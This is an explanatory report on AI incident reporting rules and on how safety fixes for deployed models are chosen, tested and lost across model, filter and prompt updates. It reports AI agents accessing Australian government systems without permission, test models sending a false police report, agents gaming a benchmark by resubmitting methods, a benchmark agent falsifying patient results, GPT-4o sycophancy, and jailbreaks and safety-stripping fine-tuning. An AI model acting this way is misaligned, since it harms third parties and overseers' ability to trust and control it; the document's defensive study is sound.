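Other laws could still require a report. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities of accidents that their products cause, though it is less clear how this applies to software used over the internet. A leak of the pupil's conversations could trigger a separate notice under data protection law. Neither law was designed to identify whether the same model is endangering pupils elsewhere.

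### Three months from access to notice in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data in Australia got into government systems without permission, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent opened private files containing general Medicare data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data.

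OpenAI said it discovered the access in August, while checking for misaligned activity by its models. On 10 September it emailed a general address at a government agency. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC, reports that the message took several days to reach Australia's cybersecurity centre. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally informed.

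The delay had three parts, and each needs a different remedy. First, OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly almost three, to notice what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have shortened this part, but the reporting deadlines in the table would not have, because they start only when the company learns of the incident. A law could also start the deadline when a company should have known of the incident, but authorities would then have to judge what a reasonable company would have noticed.

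OpenAI then took between ten and forty days to send the email, depending on when in August it learned of the access. Știrile ProTV reports that it took more than a month. A five-day deadline, like the one in the Code of Practice for serious cybersecurity breaches, would have required notice 35 days earlier if OpenAI learned on 1 August, but only five days earlier if it learned on 31 August.

The last few days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. A company can meet a reporting deadline and still fail to warn anyone if it writes to an inbox that nobody treats as urgent. Altman acknowledged to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, but the government also needed a designated address for reports and someone on duty to read them.

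A reporting deadline also helps only if it applies to the incident. Head Topics reports that the agent had not broken any current Australian law. California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report either, because nobody was killed or injured and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Australian police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

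The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, says one is to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed period. The requirement could cover misconduct by models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, and government departments will examine whether to make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model.

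Accepting the recommendations did not make reporting compulsory. The government has not decided how soon companies will have to report incidents, although Albanese said national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out a proper way to notify the government. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This could encourage early reports, provided it does not also protect companies from the consequences of the harm itself.

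### The White House statement

In October 2026 the US government appeared to go further than Australia. Anthropic had disclosed that its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, Anthropic also disclosed that the models had sent a false report of a killing to police in Philadelphia.

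The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October, told Axios in response that reporting and repairing such incidents was a national security duty and that it would not tolerate late reports. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* presents this as a new requirement, but notes that the report it relays mentions no way to check compliance and no penalties. Press accounts do not name a statute or regulation that imposes the duty.

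Officials' comments suggest that no federal rule yet requires companies to report AI incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the White House AI task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that on 12 October his deputy, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws can make a company pay for harm, but they do not generally set a deadline for reporting an AI incident to the federal government.

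The September agreement between the White House and six technology companies commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it does not legally require them to report incidents to authorities. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the agreement's standards as voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding".

In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Unless the task force identifies a comparable power or Congress passes a law requiring reports, the October statement is best understood as a political demand. Companies that sell to the government or want its goodwill may comply anyway.

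### Whether to report near misses

Reporting laws mostly apply only after someone has been harmed. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then nobody can retrieve the copies. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes near misses. Under the Code of Practice, a developer may include data on near misses in a report, but only as background to an incident that has already happened.

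Sidhu and colleagues argue that a lack of near-miss data can make hazards harder to identify. The false report to the Philadelphia police shows why near misses matter. A similar call could send armed officers to an innocent person's home, and other developers may have agents that would also make false reports. But an incident in which an AI agent only wastes police time fits none of California's four categories.

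The Frontier Model Forum objects to a broad reporting duty partly because it would produce too many reports. It also says companies would interpret a vague definition differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. The concern about volume is reasonable, since the host in the earlier example had about 5,000 false alarms a day from a single filter, and an authority that received all of them would learn almost nothing.

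But a host would leave out false alarms, because they are not near misses. It would also leave out most real violations, because a safeguard that blocks a forbidden request has worked as intended. The Forum's objection is therefore stronger against a duty to report everything "concerning" than against a short list of specific events. The Forum recommends concrete thresholds and wants the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions. Their involvement would help with technical detail, but it could also let them write definitions that exclude their own failures.

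The Forum is also concerned that short deadlines force companies to name a cause too soon. Early findings can be wrong, as the tutor's replay showed. This is a good reason to separate the first notice from the causal analysis, but not to delay the notice. The Code of Practice already separates them, and Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report. Regulators should also avoid punishing a company for an early explanation that proves wrong, as long as the company was honest about its uncertainty.

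Regulators can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, as the EU does in aviation. EU law requires airlines, pilots and others to report listed types of dangerous event, including near collisions, within 72 hours, and provides a voluntary system for other events. Aviation has decades of experience in deciding which events to list, whereas AI regulators would have to start with a few clear cases and revise the list.

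A first list of reportable incidents might include the theft of a model's weights, an agent entering outside systems without permission, and a dangerous answer that a person acted on without being harmed. Developers would report the first two, and application providers would report the third to both the developer and an authority. For lesser events, a company could send a quarterly count with a few examples. The tutor firm's report could contain just the date, the model version, the answer and the fact that a teacher took the bottle away in time.

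## Choosing where to apply a fix

Turning off chemistry protects pupils for an evening, but the tutor firm cannot leave it off for the rest of the school year. To reopen the subject safely, the firm needs a fix, meaning a lasting change that stops the dangerous answer from returning. The firm, its host and the developer can change the application prompt, tool permissions, a filter, the model's training or the account rules.

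### Five kinds of fix

The table compares these fixes for a hosted model. The speeds are rough estimates that include basic testing.

| Fix | Speed | Coverage | Side effects | Who can make it | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application prompt | Hours | One application, when the model follows the instruction | Changes in unrelated answers | Application provider | A later edit; a model that reads the instruction differently |
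| Tool permissions | Hours to days | Every attempt to use the tool in the forbidden way | Some legitimate tasks stop working or need a person's approval | Application provider; host for tools it runs | A new tool with the same powers |
| Input or output filter | Hours for a simple rule; days or weeks for a trained filter | All traffic through the filter, if it recognises the problem | Blocked harmless requests; delay and cost | Whichever company runs the filter | New wording; a changed setting; a route around the filter |
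| Model training | Weeks or months | Every application that uses the new version | Changes in behaviour for all customers, including more refusals | Developer; application provider if it can fine-tune the model | Further training; a return to an older version |
| Account rules | Minutes to days | The accounts and products where the company enforces the rule | Innocent people lose access or must prove who they are | Application provider for end users; host for customers | A new account; a product without the rule |

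Tool permissions give the strongest protection where they apply. In the earlier example, a pupil's comment led the tutor to raise a mark from 58 to 85. If the firm makes the tutor's access to school records read-only, no comment can change a mark through the tutor. An instruction to ignore such comments works only if the model recognises each one. Permissions would not prevent the toxic-gas answer, because the harm there comes from the text itself.

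The quickest fix for that answer is to change the prompt. In the replay, restoring the old prompt cut dangerous answers from 24% to 3%. But 3% is still far too high for instructions that could kill someone, so the firm also needs a filter. The firm should not list the reported tricks in the prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise companies to treat prompts as settings that a user may be able to recover.

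Retraining the model reaches the most people, including pupils of tutoring firms that never heard about the fault. It is also the hardest fix to target, because a change that makes the model more careful with thirteen-year-olds may make it less useful to a chemist. CoSAI recommends using evidence from incidents in later training.

Companies often need several fixes, but the combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of the separate benefits. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that combining defences aimed at single points rarely makes the whole system secure. If the tutor's prompt and filter both check for the words "safety poster", both will miss a request that uses another excuse.

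### Three measurements for any fix

A company can judge a fix by testing it on three sets of requests:

- The reported case: how often does the original request still produce the harmful result?
- New variants: how often do other requests for the same harmful result succeed, if nobody used them to build the fix?
- Harmless look-alikes: how often does the fix block or spoil a legitimate request that resembles the reported one?

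The company should run the same requests before and after the change, and repeat each one, since a single safe reply could be luck.

Suppose the firm has collected 40 reported requests about the gas and writes a rule that blocks any message mentioning both a poster and a cleaning product. A colleague who has not seen the rule writes 200 variants of the requests, with different excuses and wording. A chemistry teacher writes 200 harmless messages that resemble them, such as a question about which warning symbol belongs on a poster about bleach. The firm also tests a filter trained on examples. The figures are invented.

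| Fix | Reported requests blocked | New variants blocked | Harmless look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 40 of 40 (100%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Trained filter | 38 of 40 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

A firm that checked only the reported requests would choose the simple rule. Suppose that in the following week 20 pupils try new variants and 1,000 ask harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. The rule would block about 3 of the 20 dangerous requests and 450 of the harmless ones, while the trained filter would block about 17 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones. The filter still misses two reported requests, so the firm could add a narrow rule that matches only those two texts and would block almost no harmless requests.

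Testing on ordinary traffic would hide most of the damage. If the tutor receives 100,000 requests a week, 450 wrongly blocked questions would raise the refusal rate by only 0.45 percentage points. The firm could truthfully report that small increase even though nearly half of the pupils with a legitimate question about cleaning products and posters got no answer.

Each percentage is also only as reliable as its test set. With a sample of 200 variants, the rule's true rate is estimated at roughly 11% to 21%, which is precise enough to reject the rule. But that range is valid only if the colleague's variants resemble what pupils will type, which calculation alone can't establish.

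### Turning a few reports into a trained filter

A new fault may come with only one or two reported examples, too few to train a filter in the usual way. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way round this for jailbreaks. They had a language model summarise the approach used in one successful jailbreak, then write similar attempts aimed at other harmful requests. They trained an existing filter to distinguish up to 1,000 of these attempts per jailbreak type from a collection of harmless requests, then set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

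The study covered six types of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. Given one example of each type, the trained filter cut the success rate of further attempts of the same type by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. Without the generated examples, an average of 12% of attempts succeeded across both kinds of attempt, compared with about 1.3% when the team generated the full number.

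Peng and colleagues also tried filters that search for character patterns, much like the tutor firm's simple rule. After one example, these filters cut repeat attempts more than fifteenfold, but they did noticeably worse on unseen variants.

The study's evidence on harmless requests is weaker. The trained filter refused only slightly more of them. But they came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations that the dataset's makers had cleared of inappropriate content, so few would have closely resembled an attack. The filter had probably never trained on such conversations before, so part of its good result may come from learning what they look like. The tutor firm should put harmless look-alikes in its training data and keep a separate set of them for testing.

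The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise one afterwards, and they warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can cause serious harm. The toxic-gas answer could cause that kind of harm, so chemistry answers should stay disabled while the filter is being trained.

Developers train more recent filters from written rules instead of waiting for reports. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic listed the kinds of content a filter should allow and forbid, then used a language model to generate training examples of both. In automated tests, the filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by about 24%.

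A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves money by checking in two stages. A cheap first check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Part of the system uses the model's internal activity, so an application provider using a hosted model could not copy that part.

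Both refusal figures again describe ordinary traffic, so they might not show drawbacks that fall mainly on one group of users. For example, the drawbacks of the filter Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after the model's suspension probably fall mainly on programmers looking for faults in their own software.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Developers may find training fixes faster by having AI agents search for them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce failures such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for fixes to ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, made-up claims and privacy violations, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

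For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see one another's results. A monitoring model read their code before each run and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

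The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.00. The agents worked on three to five tests for each failure, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This matters for variants of a failure because Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single test did not generalise.

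Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untreated model on another test the agents had never seen. The researchers discarded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. That check is useful, but it does not cover harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model could pass it while refusing sensible questions about bleach.

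Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well their method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks.

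In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. This comparison makes the difference look especially large because the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. A human team under pressure could likewise rerun a fix's tests until they happened to pass, so a company should set the number of runs beforehand.

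The study does not show that these fixes last through later training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their main results include no test on a later release of a fixed model. They did repeat the selected methods on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held, which is evidence that a developer can reuse the methods on another model.

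The researchers tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its safety training. Agents running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents had been improving results on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score, so this result is less independent than those from the unseen tests.

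The approach works only on failures that someone already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research lacks clear criteria and is hard to supervise, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. For the tutor, a test can count answers that explain how to make a gas, but it is much harder to score whether an answer suits an anxious thirteen-year-old. A firm running an open-weight model could try the approach itself, since Anthropic has published the code.

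### Grok's image editing across several products

A fix can block a function in one product and leave it available in another. Around New Year 2026, X users were asking xAI's Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 2% of those showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

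The first response was an account rule that limited image editing to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot, the rule stopped free users only when they made the request in a public reply to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. Ajder, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), objected that anyone could pay for a month's subscription.

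In mid-January X went further. Its safety team said the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, DW reported. X also blocked users from generating such images through the Grok account or the Grok feature inside X, but only where the images were illegal.

X's announcement did not mention the standalone Grok website. Matthews (2026) reports that staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could still make such edits on 15 January. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics uploaded a photograph to Grok's own image tool and asked it to put the person in a bikini, which it did. He could also generate nudity on the website in ways that Grok on X did not allow.

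Nine journalists then tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026). According to The Independent, they made up stories in which the people in the photographs were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edit. Grok still produced sexualised images in some cases, even when a reporter said the person was a victim of abuse. However, the public Grok account was posting fewer such images than before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

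By the three measurements, X had largely dealt with the reported case, public replies on X. The same request made through another product was a variant, and it often succeeded. The effect on harmless users is less clear, but the first rule also took away one way for free users to make innocent edits. A filter on every call to the image model, or a change to the model itself, would probably have covered more products. Outsiders cannot tell what xAI changed internally, so their tests show only where the function still worked. Before closing an incident like this, a company should list every product, website and app that reaches the model and run the three measurements on each.

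The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, called X's January measures "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January. Like X's fix, Ofcom's powers had a gap. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, which leaves many chatbots partly or wholly outside the Act.

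SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did restrict the standalone service further in the UK, where it stopped users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's 14 October report, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By then, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not reached a provisional view on whether X had broken the law. Ofcom also found that account holders who had not proved they were adults could still reach some pornography on X, and X has since changed its service to close that gap.

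## Why fixes are lost when models or filters change

A fix that covers every product today can be lost when a company updates the model, the application prompt or a filter. Engineers call this a regression, meaning the return of a fault or the loss of a safeguard after a change. Regressions are easy to cause by accident because the person making a change often does not know that an old fix depended on the part they are replacing.

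Suppose the tutor firm resumed chemistry tutoring after three fixes. The developer retrained the model to refuse requests about the toxic gas, the host added a filter trained on such requests, and the firm reworded its application prompt. A year later, the companies have changed the model, the filter and the prompt, and a pupil gets the dangerous answer again.

### A successor trained without the correction

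Retraining a model to refuse a request changes the weights of only that version. If the developer builds the next version from a new base model, the refusal may not carry over unless someone adds the corrective examples to the new training data. These examples may be left out because the team that fixed the old version didn't tell the team building the new one, or because training started before anyone found the fault.

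OpenAI fixed a harmless fault too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5. Some of its models had begun mentioning goblins and other creatures too often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the rewards it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it showed more of the habit than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality.

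OpenAI then added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, which dealt with the habit only in that product. If the fault had been the toxic-gas answer, a tutor built on GPT-5.5 would have needed its own instruction.

A fault can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI, quoted by Engadget, says that later training can spread a habit that earlier training rewarded, especially if a developer reuses the model's outputs as examples. Correcting the old model does not remove the fault from text it has already written.

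### GPT-4o's sycophancy update

New training can also weaken a behaviour that nobody meant to change, because a model's behaviours all depend on the same weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

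OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if reward signals score them highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

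In an invented example, a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Training favours whichever reply has the higher weighted total.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Moving 20% of the weight to user feedback leaves the candid reply with the higher total score. Two such changes together give the flattering reply the higher total, even though the main signal's scores for both replies are unchanged. A developer that tested each change alone would find nothing wrong.

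Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its written rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company decided to trust the positive results and later called this "the wrong call".

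The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies, and a model trained to earn approval would naturally do well on them. A test that relies on the same signal as the training is likely to miss the same faults.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

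OpenAI then promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. OpenAI would also announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be small. Companies that rely on a model need such announcements so that they know when to recheck their old fixes.

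OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, which would have given better evidence of the cause. The case also differs slightly from the tutor's, because OpenAI lost a general restraint on flattery rather than a fix for one reported fault.

### Fine-tuning by a customer

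An application provider can remove a fix from its own copy of a model without changing anyone else's. Suppose the tutor firm fine-tunes the model on 5,000 homework exchanges that all end in a helpful answer. Because none contains a refusal, the model may become more willing to answer any question. The firm sees better help with homework, and the developer's tests still show a safe model because they are run on the original.

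A firm can weaken a model's safety training by accident when it fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safety training, though less severely.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that change after release, describes several related ways to lose a safeguard. Some involve adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company trains for one task and loads alongside the main model:

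- Fine-tuning for one task can change what the model refuses in others.
- An adapter that seems harmless in testing can have wider effects inside a working agent. The tutor firm might test an adapter for writing feedback and then load it into a version that can edit school records.
- Merging several adapters can invalidate the safety tests of each one, because nobody tested the combination.
- Unlearning, which is training meant to remove a behaviour or piece of knowledge, can hide it without removing it completely. It may reappear when someone rewords the request or fine-tunes the model again.

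The last of these is the clearest threat to a fix. A developer could correctly report that its model no longer explains how to make the gas, and a customer's fine-tuning could then bring the explanation back. The list covers possible failures, without estimates of how likely each one is.

A host can test a fine-tuned copy of a model before running it, but when a firm fine-tunes downloaded weights, nobody else may know that the copy exists. In both cases, the firm has to fine-tune the successor when the original model is retired, and the same 5,000 examples may affect the new model differently.

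### A prompt written for the old model

People write prompts by trial and error and stop when the current model does what they want. The finished prompt may depend on behavior that the next model does not have. In the tutor's replay, an instruction to answer directly caused few failures with the old model and many with the new one.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of how Claude models handled coding prompts. Prompts for database and login functions gave mostly stable results, but prompts that required a fixed data format did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and some models added explanations when asked only for code. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on the first day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the host may have changed something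 without notice, but ordinary variation between replies could also explain a single failure.

A safeguard can fail when a new model formats its replies differently. Suppose the tutor firm's prompt tells the model to start each reply with SAFE or UNSAFE, and the firm's software hides any reply that starts with UNSAFE. If the new model writes a friendly sentence first, the software doesn't find UNSAFE at the start and shows the reply to the pupil. This can happen even though the new model may judge danger as well as the old one did.

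Keeping an old prompt can also make a new model too cautious. If a firm repeated a warning four times to restrain the old model, a successor that follows instructions more closely may refuse ordinary chemistry questions.

### Filters that companies replace or remove

After the developer retrained the model, it refused nearly every request for the gas, so an output filter had almost nothing to block. The filter still added delay and sometimes blocked harmless homework, so an engineer trying to save money could reasonably call it redundant and switch it off. If the next model then stops refusing these requests, there will be no filter to block its answers.

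Anthropic's engineers made this kind of mistake in 2025, when they exposed the compiler bug by removing a workaround they thought they no longer needed.

Replacing a filter can be just as risky. The host may move to a newer filter that does better on average but was not trained on the examples from the tutor's incident. The firm may also have added a narrow rule for two requests that its trained filter missed. Without a note explaining why the rule exists, the person who sets up the new filter has no reason to copy it.

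A new model can break an unchanged filter. Some of Anthropic's newer filters use the model's internal activity, which differs between models, so Anthropic will probably have to retrain them for each release. A filter that reads only text can also do worse if the new model gives the same dangerous advice in a different style.

### How a filter can hide a weaker model

When a model and an output filter work in sequence, a dangerous answer reaches the pupil only if both fail:

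share that gets through = share of requests on which the model fails × share of those failures that the filter misses

Suppose the firm tests the tutor with dangerous requests. The old model fails on 2% of them, and the filter misses 5% of those failures, so 0.1% of all the requests get past both. The next table shows what happens as the companies change each part. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Filter | Model fails | Filter misses | Gets through |
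|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| New | Original | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| New | Stricter | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| New | Later replacement | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Old | Later replacement | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| New | None | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The new model is ten times as likely to fail as the old one. With the original filter, the share of dangerous answers that get through rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the host introduces a stricter filter on the same day, the share stays at 0.1%, and a firm that tests only the finished tutor will see no difference.

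The weakness shows when someone changes the filter again. A new filter that misses 30% of the model's failures leaves a 6% failure rate, compared with 0.6% for the old model with the same filter. The person who approved the new filter may get the blame, although the model had lost most of its own protection months earlier. Anyone who uses the new model without a filter, for instance by downloading its weights, faces the full 20% failure rate.

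The filter's records could have served as a warning. For 1,000 dangerous test requests, the original filter would have blocked 19 replies from the old model, while the stricter filter would have blocked 199 from the new one. A company that sees only the number of blocks might conclude that its filter has improved, when the model is producing ten times as many dangerous answers.

These calculations assume independence, meaning that the filter is equally likely to miss any failure, regardless of which model produced it or what kind of request caused it. As with the two-step review of alarms, this assumption is often false. For example, a question disguised as a request for safety advice may get past both the model and the filter.

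Suppose the new model fails on 200 of 1,000 requests, and 20 of those failures resemble the old model's. The filter misses 5% of these, or one. The other 180 are disguised as safety advice, and the filter misses half, or 90. In total, 91 answers get through, or 9.1% of requests, instead of the 1% expected from multiplying the model's 20% failure rate by the filter's old 5% miss rate. If the 180 new failures were so blatant that the filter caught them all, only one answer would get through, or 0.1%. The firm therefore has to measure how often the filter misses the new model's failures rather than reuse the old 5% figure.

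A miss rate of 5% may also be optimistic. In tests of 49 models, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that added defences stopped about a third to a half of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. Those defences included methods other than filters, such as rewording prompts, and a filter built for one known fault can do much better. But an added defence often cannot make up for a much weaker model.

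### Safety across model versions

Several studies have compared models with their successors, and none found steady improvement. They measure different things, so their figures cannot be combined.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests and repeatedly altered them, keeping the versions that worked best against each model. A smaller language model judged whether each reply was harmful. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random starting points.

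| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests that succeeded | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. But with only three runs per model, even a result this consistent cannot reach the usual standard for statistical significance, and Mitra does not claim that it does. Results also differed widely by subject, which the overall rates don't show. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate fell from 83% to 2% for attacks about cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% for attacks about misinformation.

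The judge is another weak point. A larger model rechecked 46 replies that the first judge had called harmful and agreed on 34. The model generations also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images. Mitra suggests that adding image processing disrupted the earlier safety training, but changes in the training data or method could also explain the result.

When Mitra replayed attacks developed against one model generation on the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. On Gemma 3, at most 6.7% succeeded, compared with 33.7% of attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A company that tested Gemma 3 only with old attacks would have missed most of its weaknesses. Newer attacks also worked poorly on older models, so the low figures do not prove that Google had fixed the old weaknesses. Many attacks may work mainly on the model they were developed against.

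Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, studied misconduct by the model itself. They gave agents 40 simulated jobs in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. Each job had two versions, one that required the agent to reach the target and one that only gave it an incentive to. In one job, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the test results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

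Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors on the same jobs. The share of runs with a serious violation rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. The average severity of misconduct fell by more than chance would explain in three of the five families whose rates fell. The percentages do not predict how often these agents would misbehave at work, because the jobs were artificial, other language models judged the results without human checks, and every agent ran in the same simple setup.

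For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had professional testers write 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images. They sent the same prompts to four models and later to their four successors, and collected 82,256 ratings of the replies from human judges. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, and less often on the newer Pixtral model. The paper also reports an improvement for Qwen, but its rates for the two Qwen models are almost equal. The other changes it reports do not match its rates for each model either, so the study is better evidence of whether attack success rose or fell than of how much it changed.

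Part of the change may have been deliberate. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors. Developers often try to reduce unnecessary refusals, and a model that answers more questions has more chances to say something harmful. Different people rated the second set of replies, which could also have affected the comparison.

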